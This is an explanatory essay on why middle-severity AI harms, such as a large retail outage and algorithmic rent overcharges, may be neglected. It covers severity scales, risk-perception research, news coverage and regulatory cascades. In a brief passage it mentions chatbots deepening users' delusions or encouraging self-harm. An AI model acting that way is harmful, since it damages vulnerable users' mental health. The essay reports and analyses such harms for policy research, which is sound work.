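# Neglected middle-severity AI harms and the bias toward dramatic risks

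## What counts as a middle-severity AI harm

Middle-severity AI harms cause more than minor damage but less than a catastrophe, such as a failure that kills a dozen people or a fraud that costs half a billion dollars. Some researchers argue that governments, companies and journalists give these harms less attention than their size warrants. One proposed reason is that people favor dramatic risks, which come as vivid, sudden events such as tornadoes, murders or attacks. People who rely on the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, and dramatic events are easy to recall. The claim that middle-severity harms are neglected is hard to test, partly because writers use words like "severe" and "catastrophic" for amounts of harm that differ by a factor of hundreds.

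In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in a single week. During one six-hour outage, millions of customers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. AI's part in this is disputed. Fortune (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that an internal Amazon document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, the company said, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

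In the other case, the harm builds slowly. Many large American landlords set rents with pricing software, much of it from RealPage. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that tenants in these homes pay about $70 a month extra, or 4% of rent, for a total of about $3.8 billion in 2023. Those figures imply roughly 4.5 million homes, and the tenants may never know they are paying more. Bisnow's *Rent-Setting Algorithms Added $3.8B To Tenants' Bills In 2023* links the estimate to RealPage's "AI Revenue Management" tool. In Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025), a RealPage spokeswoman called the White House report "riddled with flawed assumptions". The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its algorithm lets landlords push rents up together.

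### The five-level scale

To compare cases like these, one needs a scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, built one for a study run from MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method: experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 points across five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covers ten kinds of harm. Four of them, abridged, look like this:

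| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained leak of basic data | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Election interference, wide misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
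| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Institutions break down, authoritarians take over |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes permanent |

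Middle-severity harm is level 3 or 4, and catastrophic harm is level 5, though some laws use "catastrophic" for far smaller losses. The rent overcharge is level 4 by the Council's total. Six hours without checkout at a retailer of Amazon's size very probably cost more than $1 million, which would put the outage at level 3 or above, regardless of how much of it was due to AI.

The scale has serious faults, several of which Saeri and colleagues point out. Level 4 covers about 100 to 1 million deaths, so one crashed airliner and the destruction of a large city get the same rating. A safety measure that cut a disaster from 900,000 deaths to 200 would not change its level. Injuries without deaths stay at level 2 however many people suffer them. Taken literally, the scale would rate a faulty medical device that disabled 5,000 people but killed nobody as "minor".

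The money column has a gap between levels 4 and 5. Saeri and colleagues first set the floor of level 5 at $10 billion. During pilot testing they raised it to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year and because other work on global catastrophes tends to use a threshold of $100 billion or higher. They didn't raise the ceiling of level 4 to match, so a $50 billion loss, which the draft scale would have counted as catastrophic, now has no level. It is still a middle-severity harm, because it is above minor and below catastrophic.

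The scale has no column for psychological harm, so a chatbot that deepens a user's delusions registers only if it also causes other damage, such as an injury or a large financial loss. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same scale to reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The tracker has since gained three categories: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The category for psychological harm was overdue. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted 148 newly logged incidents by theme and placed 11 under chatbots and risks such as self-harm, delusion and violence.

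The columns also don't match one another in severity. An authoritarian takeover of a country shares level 4 with a $100 million loss, which few people would call an equal harm. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also warn that people may find the thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social and economic change, and that this could have skewed the ratings. If so, the scale itself may be subject to the bias toward vivid events. The scoring also works against risks with many mild effects, because experts had to use the highest level whenever a risk could cause several types of harm, according to MIT FutureTech. A risk that does level 3 damage in six columns therefore scores no higher than one that does level 3 damage in a single column.

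Other scales use different cutoffs. An older scale from the AI Incident Database rates injuries without deaths as "moderate" and a small number of deaths as "severe". OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) has only three grades of actual harm, namely incident, serious incident and disaster. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". It sets the number of deaths at each level first, then converts deaths into equivalent amounts of money, lost jobs and other damage. This makes the columns for different kinds of harm match, but someone has to decide how many lost jobs equal one death.

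The numbers on any severity scale only rank harms. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) notes that, for similar severity labels, ranking harms from lower to higher does not justify treating neighbouring levels as equally spaced. A level 4 harm therefore cannot be assumed to be twice as bad as a level 2 harm, and any average of the levels is hard to interpret, including the mean severity scores that Saeri and colleagues report.

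Trained people also disagree about where a case belongs. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated ten incidents, each on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to rely on a one-level difference between two harms.

### How bad one event is, and how bad the total is

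A severity rating can describe a single event or the combined harm of many, and the two ratings can differ by several levels. MIT's tracker rates incidents one at a time, and its makers say that using the scale this way misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

The Delphi survey asked experts how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk over five years. One expert could take that to mean the worst single event, and another the total harm. Saeri and colleagues raised the money threshold because of annual losses, so they were evidently thinking of totals, at least for money. The scale is based on a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* lists severity and spread as separate factors to be added in later versions, which is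 a cleaner way to treat them.

An invented example shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose a phone company's AI billing assistant overcharges one million customers by $400 each over a year. Every one of those losses is under $10,000 and therefore level 1. An investigator who took up the complaints singly would write "negligible" a million times. The total is

1,000,000 × $400 = $400 million,

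which is level 4. Now suppose an AI trading system loses one bank $400 million in an afternoon. That is also level 4, and nobody would need to add anything up to see it. With a million victims, the total reaches level 3 at just $1 per person and level 4 at $100 per person.

Adding up harms works for money and for counts of people whose data has leaked, but not for injuries on this scale, because no number of sprained wrists equals a death unless someone decides how many sprains count as one death. Equal financial losses can also cause unequal harm, since losing $400 is an annoyance for one household and means losing the rent money for another.

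For losses that may never happen, the comparable measure is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of a $40 billion loss has an expected harm of $400 million, the same as the certain overcharge in the example. Society may still have reason to treat the two differently, because a single $40 billion loss could do damage that a million small bills would not.

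### Diffuse, cumulative, catastrophic and existential harm

A diffuse harm is spread over so many people that each share looks small. A cumulative harm builds up through repetition or over time, with no single decisive event. The rent overcharge is both, since it affects millions of homes and recurs every month. A harm can also be only one of these. A data breach that costs ten million people $20 each in one night is diffuse but not cumulative. Scheduling software that ruins one worker's sleep for years causes cumulative harm to that worker alone.

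The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies risks by scope, which ranges from one person to all future generations, and by severity for those affected, which may be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces his classification. A fatal robotaxi crash has a narrow scope and crushing severity, while higher rents have a wide scope and, for most tenants, endurable severity.

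Some harms are standing conditions that continue across a population with no clear start, end or separate incident. They fit badly into incident databases. In the data behind *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, 24 of 1,498 incidents fall under socioeconomic and environmental harms, compared with 567 under malicious actors. Those counts don't measure the amount of harm. Atherton placed only 5 of the 148 new incidents under jobs, pricing and profiling, and warns that clusters in the database partly reflect what its editors chose to research.

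Definitions of the most severe harms vary widely. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, and humanity can still recover. Saeri and colleagues set their threshold at 1 million deaths and acknowledge that this is lenient compared with the 800 million used in a forecasting tournament. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The five-level scale has no separate level for it, so a disaster that kills 2 million people and one that ends the species are both level 5. The difference matters greatly for setting priorities, because people can rebuild and write better rules after a catastrophe, but nobody can after an existential disaster. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers cite this as a reason to work on preventing rare extreme harms as well as on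 present ones.

### What it means to neglect a harm

A harm is neglected if it gets less effort than it should, judged by how much harm one more unit of effort would prevent. Shares of news coverage or research papers don't measure this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that journalists write ten times as much about engineered pandemics as about rent software. Another $10 million spent on preventing pandemics would avert $200 million in expected harm, while the same sum spent on policing rent software would avert $30 million. Pandemics would then be the more neglected of the two. If the two returns were swapped, rent software would be more neglected, even with the same coverage.

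Claims that a harm is neglected often don't show what more attention would achieve. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) write that researchers and others have spent much less time on AI's near-term harms than industry and government have spent on its benefits, opportunities and risks. They also give a plausible reason why these harms stay hidden, which is that developers have little incentive to admit to them unless the law requires reporting. Even if they are right, this shows that attention is uneven but not what more of it would achieve. The Delphi study doesn't show this either, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easily each risk could be reduced. They note that a catastrophic risk nobody knows how to reduce may call for a different response from a moderate one that is very easy to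 fix.

Direct estimates of what the next dollar would prevent are rare. Four questions, asked of each harm in turn, give a rougher test:

1. **How large is it?** The answer should cover both the single event and the total.
2. **Who must report it?** Laws and company policies set a severity threshold, the amount of harm at which they start to require action. TIME reports that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the reporting thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53.
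3. **Who is responsible for it?** Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into capability (who can address the harm), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose actions contribute to it). Where many parties share responsibility, they warn of an "accountability sink", in which none of them holds it. With rents, the software seller, the landlords and the competition authorities each have a part.
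4. **What are people spending on it or studying about it?** Money and research time are the nearest available measure of present effort.

A large harm may well be neglected if nobody has to report it, no one is clearly responsible for it, and it receives little funding, because inexpensive remedies may still be untried. These signs don't prove neglect, since funding may also be low because no one has found a remedy that works.

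## How people and news media judge dramatic and quiet risks

Much of the evidence for a bias toward dramatic risks comes from research on causes of death. Governments count deaths, so researchers can compare the counts with people's estimates and with newspaper coverage. The usual explanation for the bias is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973.

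The shortcut often works, because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. But as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears*, a recent disaster or a film like *Jaws* also makes an event easy to recall. Purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then fall steadily as memories fade. The shortcut can also make people underestimate disasters. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people on flood plains treated recent floods as roughly the worst they needed to worry about. People who rely on the shortcut are therefore likely to worry too much about a disaster everyone remembers and too little about one that has never happened.

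### The 1978 experiments

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied how people judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. These ranged from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 Americans a year. The researchers expected people to overestimate dramatic causes and underestimate "quiet killers". In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, compared 106 pairs of causes. For each pair, they picked the more likely cause of death and estimated how many times more likely it was. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students picked stroke. On average, the students thought accidents were 25 times as deadly as stroke.

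In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. As a starting point, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the answers from the group given the motor vehicle figure. The averages are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very large guesses than ordinary averages are.

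| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate ÷ typical estimate for a cause this common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.32 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.77 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 6.77 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 |
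| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 |

Later writers often misread the result in the last column. People generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. To separate that tendency from errors about particular causes, Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve showing the typical estimate for a cause of any given frequency, and called a cause overestimated if its estimate lay above the curve. Homicide counts as overestimated by this standard, even though participants guessed fewer than half the actual number. So do motor vehicle accidents, although this group had been given a figure of 50,000, slightly below the true 55,350. That figure is more than six times the curve's value. For homicide, the study shows only that people's estimates were high *compared with their estimates for other causes about as common*.

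Estimates were high for botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer, and low for asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stomach cancer, stroke and heart disease. This mostly fits the hypothesis, but lightning is surely dramatic, and estimates of deaths from it were only a third of the typical estimate. Estimates of deaths from pregnancy, childbirth and abortion were three times the typical estimate. Drama may not explain every error. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that students, being young, know few people who have died of a stroke and more who have died in car crashes.

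The researchers also read their local Oregon newspaper on 184 days in 1975. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was more common, and gave 5,043 square inches to homicide and 357 to suicide. Slovic and colleagues report that in a follow-up count of two newspapers on opposite coasts, there were about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide.

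People's errors followed a pattern similar to the newspapers' coverage. With actual frequency held constant, the correlation between people's estimates and the number of deaths each paper reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. Slovic and colleagues warned against concluding that the news had caused the errors, since editors may also print what readers already care about.

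Warning people about the problem didn't help. In a final experiment, participants tried to improve on earlier wrong answers. Those who had read an explanation of how publicity and vivid memories distort judgment improved 53.8% of the answers on average, compared with 52.4% for those who hadn't read it.

### Dread and the unknown

A person can know that a hazard kills few people and still fear it. To find out why, Slovic and other psychologists asked people to rate hazards on characteristics such as whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it and how familiar it is. These ratings tend to vary along two dimensions, called *dread* and *unknown* risk. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. Unknown risks are those that seem new or unfamiliar, with invisible or delayed effects.

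In one survey of 30 hazards, students' and League members' ratings of overall risk closely followed how much they dreaded a hazard and how deadly they expected a mishap to be. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents dreaded them much less. According to Slovic and colleagues, opponents of nuclear power expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetimes and imagined hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths. The researchers did not call this fear irrational, because experts disagreed about the odds of an accident and had been wrong about radiation before.

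In an experiment by Peter Sandman and colleagues, described in *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002), participants judged either nuclear waste, which tends to provoke outrage, or radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. When the stated risk was the same, people saw nuclear waste as the greater threat and were more willing to act against it. Outrage had about as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

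### Neglecting probability and scale

Sunstein uses the term *probability neglect* for cases in which people with strong feelings about an outcome focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Unlike the availability heuristic, which leads people to misjudge the probability, probability neglect can occur even when people know how likely the outcome is.

In a study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people imagined an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The median offer to avoid the shock rose by only 43%, even though the expected harm was 99 times as high.

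Sunstein tried something similar with 83 law students, who said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold higher risk raised the average payment by 173% (from about $71 to $194) when the description of the cancer was plain, and by 81% (from about $133 to $241) when it was gruesome. The difference was in the direction he predicted but was not statistically significant, so the study adds little to the case for a special effect of emotion. Like many others, it does show that payments rise much more slowly than the probability of harm.

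Probability neglect can also make people worry too little. Sunstein notes that people often sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe", and treat the safe ones as zero risk. In one study, participants read that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. An unlikely catastrophe could therefore cause alarm or no concern, depending on whether people picture it happening.

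Slovic and colleagues put the chance of a fatal car accident at about one in 3.5 million per trip. Over 50 years and 40,000 trips, that adds up to roughly a 1% chance of death, and the chance of at least one disabling injury reaches 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favorably than people who considered one trip at a time. This is encouraging for anyone trying to draw attention to cumulative harms, although the researchers had not tested whether the change in attitude would last or lead people to wear seat belts.

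People's concern also grows far more slowly than the number of people harmed, which is called *scope insensitivity*. One experiment on serious road injuries, which Sunstein also cites, found that people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. In a city of a million, the larger cut would spare 120 people instead of 40. The evidence is indirect because participants were valuing a change in risk and were not asked to compare 40 victims with 120.

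Scope insensitivity should make people underrate the largest harms. If concern rose by only 20% each time the number of victims tripled, a disaster with a million victims would cause only about three times as much concern as one with a thousand. Catastrophes would then get too little attention compared with middle-severity harms, the reverse of what critics of dramatic AI scenarios claim.

### Re-analysing the 1978 result

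Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointed out that nobody had tested the 1978 result statistically, though psychologists had treated it as settled for decades. Lichtenstein and colleagues had only looked at which causes of death lay above or below their curve and described the pattern. Pachur searched 816 articles for later studies that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for at least half of the same causes. He found only two, both of which he had co-written, a 2005 study with 45 participants in Germany and a 2012 study with 85 in Switzerland.

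Pachur relied on remarks in the 1970s papers to class 22 causes of death as dramatic and 17 as not. He left out suicide and pregnancy because the papers gave no basis for classing them. Lichtenstein and colleagues had written some of the remarks after seeing people's estimates, so a test of the 1978 data that uses these labels is partly circular. For example, they called stomach cancer a quiet killer in a list of causes that people had underestimated. Pachur also had 250 Americans rate how dramatic each cause was, from 1 to 9, which avoids this problem.

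To compare estimates, coverage and actual deaths, he converted each into a relative rank:

relative rank = (r − 1) / (N − 1),

where r is a cause's position, counting up from the rarest, and N is the number of causes. The rarest cause gets 0 and the most common gets 1. In the 1978 data, homicide was actually 29th of 41, a relative rank of 28/40 = 0.70. People's estimates put it 34th, or 0.825, and the Oregon newspaper's count of reported deaths put it 39th, or 0.95. The distortion is the difference from the actual rank, so for homicide it was +0.125 in people's estimates and +0.25 in the newspaper.

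Pachur then tested whether dramatic causes had larger upward distortions than quiet ones. He controlled for each cause's actual rank, because rare causes tend to move up in rank whether or not they are dramatic. He reported Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two explanations. A factor of 8 means the data are eight times as likely if drama matters as if it doesn't. By convention, a factor above 3 is at least moderate evidence for an effect, one below 1/3 is at least moderate evidence against it, and anything between is inconclusive.

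| Data | Coverage, using labels | Coverage, using ratings | Estimates, using labels | Estimates, using ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 | 28,120 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 19,907 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All three | 2,430 | 210,914 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Coverage favored dramatic causes in all three countries, although the German evidence based on the labels is weak. Across the three datasets, drama raised a cause's position in the news by the equivalent of about ten places in a list of 41. It raised a cause's position in people's estimates by about one place, and the margin of error included zero. The bias in estimates appeared in the 1978 data, even with the independent ratings, but not in the German or Swiss data.

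The case against the bias is weaker when more studies are included. Pachur found eight more datasets with estimates but no measure of coverage. None gave even moderate evidence for the bias, and many gave evidence against it. But when he pooled all 11 datasets, the Bayes factors were inconclusive (0.40 and 0.67), and the analysis using ratings showed a small effect whose margin of error excluded zero. *People don't overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024), a press release from his university, the Technical University of Munich, overstates the evidence by presenting the extra studies as confirming his conclusion. A large bias in frequency estimates now looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

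People tend to underestimate how common the leading causes of death are and overestimate how common rare ones are. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* reports the same pattern in Britain, where people underestimated cancer and heart disease and overestimated injuries and infections. Many dramatic causes are also rare, so this error is easy to mistake for a bias toward dramatic risks.

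### Why people might discount the news

To explain why people's estimates aren't skewed like the news, Pachur proposes that people asked how common a cause of death is think of people they know and largely set aside what they have seen in the news. All three studies had asked participants about deaths in their social circles. Those deaths predicted the estimates well, with a Bayes factor of about 120. The Bayes factor for media coverage was 0.17, which is evidence against a link. Relying on friends and relatives also makes sense, because deaths in people's social circles matched the national ranking more closely than news coverage did. People may still be using availability, but with examples from a better source. However, the evidence is correlational and doesn't show directly which memories people used.

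Estimates based on people's social circles could miss both unprecedented catastrophes and harms that victims don't notice. People can't know victims of a catastrophe that has never happened, and tenants who don't know that software has raised their rent can't count themselves or their neighbors as victims. However, Pachur studied only familiar causes of death and did not test this.

Ranks also show only the order of the causes, not the distances between them. In the 1978 group that received the motor vehicle figure, the average estimates implied that heart disease killed three times as many people as homicide, when it actually killed 39 times as many. In ranks, that thirteenfold error becomes a rise of five places for homicide and a fall of three for heart disease. Pachur concedes that his measure is conservative, but replies that it was sensitive enough to find the 1978 bias. He adds that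 the obvious alternative, taking logarithms, would force him to drop causes with no deaths, since zero has no logarithm. Those are fair reasons for using ranks to test the original claim, but anyone setting a budget also needs to know how much larger one harm is than another.

### News coverage and deaths in 2023

Later and much larger counts support the finding about coverage. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes, which together accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023, with articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease made up 29% of these deaths and 2.8% of the New York Times coverage. Dividing the share of coverage by the share of deaths gives

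2.8 / 29 ≈ 0.10,

so heart disease got about a tenth of the coverage that its share of deaths would imply. For homicide the same ratio was 43, and for terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country that year, it was over 18,000. The three outlets differed little, despite their politics.

The terrorism ratio is inflated because the article count includes coverage of terrorism in conflicts, while the death count covers only the United States (Acisu, 2025, methodology note). The homicide search also included words such as "assault" and "shooting", which don't always involve a death. These choices affect the size of the ratios much more than the general pattern, which was similar when Acisu repeated the count with more than 200 American outlets. *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes a count of 823,406 articles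 from 1999 to 2020 that found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

News coverage depends on more than drama. In *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020) looked at underlying causes such as smoking and diet. Tobacco was responsible for nearly 16% of American deaths but got the least coverage of any cause in one of their news databases. Poor diet got the most, although it is hardly dramatic. Novelty also matters. Our World in Data points out that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a daily headline about it would always be the same.

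News coverage doesn't have to match death statistics, and Our World in Data doesn't claim that it should. A mismatch also doesn't prove that a risk is neglected.

These counts show that journalists favor sudden events with identifiable victims over slow, common ones. They don't show a preference for catastrophes over smaller harms, because a typical murder kills one person, which puts it at level 3 on the five-level scale, within the range of middle-severity harm. If AI coverage follows the same pattern, a fatal robotaxi crash will get plenty of attention, and billions of dollars in rent overcharges will get much less. The counts leave out extinction and other unprecedented disasters because there are no death statistics to compare with their coverage.

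### From frequency to worry

There is strong evidence that news coverage is skewed and doubtful evidence that people's estimates of how often risks occur are skewed too, but neither shows what people worry about or want governments to act on. In a 2024 Pew survey that Our World in Data cites, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned that crime would affect them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely got such news. The news may have caused the worry, but worried people may also follow crime news more closely, and some of them may live in more dangerous places.

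Other research on this link is mixed. Pachur mentions a comparison of Americans and Hungarians in which differences in perceived risk matched differences in news coverage, and a study over time in which perceived risk did not change along with coverage. He accepts that the media can influence how concerned people are, and limits his own finding to estimates of frequency.

Worry can also be out of proportion to deaths without being a mistake. Someone may know that terrorism kills very few Americans and still want the government to spend heavily on stopping it, because attackers act on purpose and could do far worse next time. Judging whether that spending is too high would require estimates of the chance of a much larger attack and of what the next dollar would prevent, not just death statistics. Sunstein expects strong fears to produce demands for regulation even when the probability of harm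 is low, so the public's priorities could affect policy even if its estimates of how often harms occur are fairly accurate.

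## How regulators respond to sudden disasters and slow harms

Public alarm about a danger can lead to laws even when many scientists consider the danger small. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how alarm spreads through an *availability cascade*. When some people publicly express worry about a danger, others notice it and find it more plausible, then voice worries of their own.

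People join in for two reasons. In an informational cascade, people who know little about chemical waste may reasonably treat their neighbors' fear as evidence. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger may go along with the others, or keep quiet, to avoid looking callous. As doubters fall silent, the alarm looks unanimous, and the remaining doubters find it harder to speak. Kuran and Sunstein call those who try to start cascades *availability entrepreneurs*. Many are activists, but some are companies, officials or journalists.

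Kuran and Sunstein treat it as established that people underestimate causes of death that get little publicity, but Pachur's re-analysis has since cast doubt on that finding. Reputational cascades can occur even if the finding is wrong, because people can go along with an alarm they privately reject.

### From Love Canal to the Superfund law

Their most detailed case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local board of education for $1. A neighborhood of more than 200 houses grew up around the site, with a school and a playground on top of the old canal.

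In 1976, after several years of unusually heavy rain and snow, the canal overflowed. Local newspapers reported burned children, sickening smells and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged that they posed no threat and that the water was safe to drink.

Residents' lawsuits kept the story in the news. In June 1978 it caught the attention of Lois Gibbs, a local housewife. She went door to door, became president of the homeowners' association and eventually appeared on national television. She urged residents to report every possible symptom to doctors and officials, even a couple of extra pimples. Her group once took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol. She later described this as a way to stay in the news.

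In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency and tried to move pregnant women and children under two. The other residents asked why their own health mattered less. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency. Within days, scientists warned that people were exaggerating the danger. An expert panel that Carey set up in 1980 endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but it had little influence. That May, the New York Times ran a front-page story on a study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The EPA's reviewers had not finished with the study, and scientists later rejected it as flawed. After the story ran, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

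Later in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. The EPA had been drafting such a law before the 1978 coverage, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage.

Kuran and Sunstein argue that the money spent on Superfund could have done far more good elsewhere. Tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, and poor diet and lack of exercise another 300,000. They believe tax incentives and information campaigns on diet and exercise could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year at a much lower cost. This is the right kind of comparison for judging neglect, but they offer no evidence that such campaigns would have saved that many lives.

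They also describe the health risk at Love Canal as unproven, citing government studies that found no abnormal health trends among residents. That conclusion is less secure than it was in 1999. In a follow-up study published in 2011, New York State health researchers found about 40% more premature births than expected among women who had lived in the area before the evacuation, though the study can't show that the chemicals were responsible.

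Love Canal was a slow harm. Chemicals leaked for years without an explosion or any death that investigators could trace to them. It drew an enormous response because it happened in one neighborhood, with frightened families and a persistent spokesperson. A slow harm can therefore set off a cascade if reporters can visit it, but they have no obvious place to go to cover a rent overcharge spread across millions of homes.

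### When the alarm is about the wrong thing

A cascade can also follow a sudden disaster and direct attention to the wrong cause. In 1996, TWA Flight 800 crashed off New York, killing all 230 people on board, and many Americans suspected terrorism. According to Kuran and Sunstein, there are signs that officials didn't believe this but pretended to take it seriously because dismissing it would have seemed callous. A White House commission proposed new security measures within 45 days of its creation, and President Bill Clinton approved most of them within another month. The measures cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year, and the total cost, including costs to airlines and passengers, may have exceeded $6 billion.

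In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that fuel vapor in the center tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit. One of the main remedies was equipment to make that vapor less flammable, but the Federal Aviation Administration didn't require it until 2008, twelve years after the explosion. The false explanation had led to new rules within months. Even so, terrorism was a bigger danger than it seemed when Kuran and Sunstein wrote that the security measures might not save any lives. Two years later, those measures failed to stop hijackers who killed almost 3,000 people.

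The third case concerns Alar, a chemical used on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television program *60 Minutes* publicized the estimate, schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the original figure. Some scientists still defended the alarm years later. The growers' loss would be level 4 on the five-level scale, so an exaggerated fear can cause middle-severity harm.

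Kuran and Sunstein chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases can't show how often cascades lead to bad rules. They also accept that some cascades do good. People who complained about second-hand smoke once risked seeming petty, and activists made it easier to object. The same pressure to conform can also keep people quiet about dangers that turn out to be serious.

### What the EPA's own staff found in 1987

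Stronger evidence of misplaced priorities comes from *Unfinished Business*, a 1987 study in which about 75 EPA managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems the agency might address. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the EPA's policy analysis, explains its methods in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). Separate groups ranked the problems for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They didn't combine the four rankings, and no problem ranked high in all four or low in all four.

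The staff's rankings often differed both from the agency's effort and from the concerns that Americans expressed in polls. Here are some of the problems that Morgenstern mentions:

| Problem | Staff's estimate of risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
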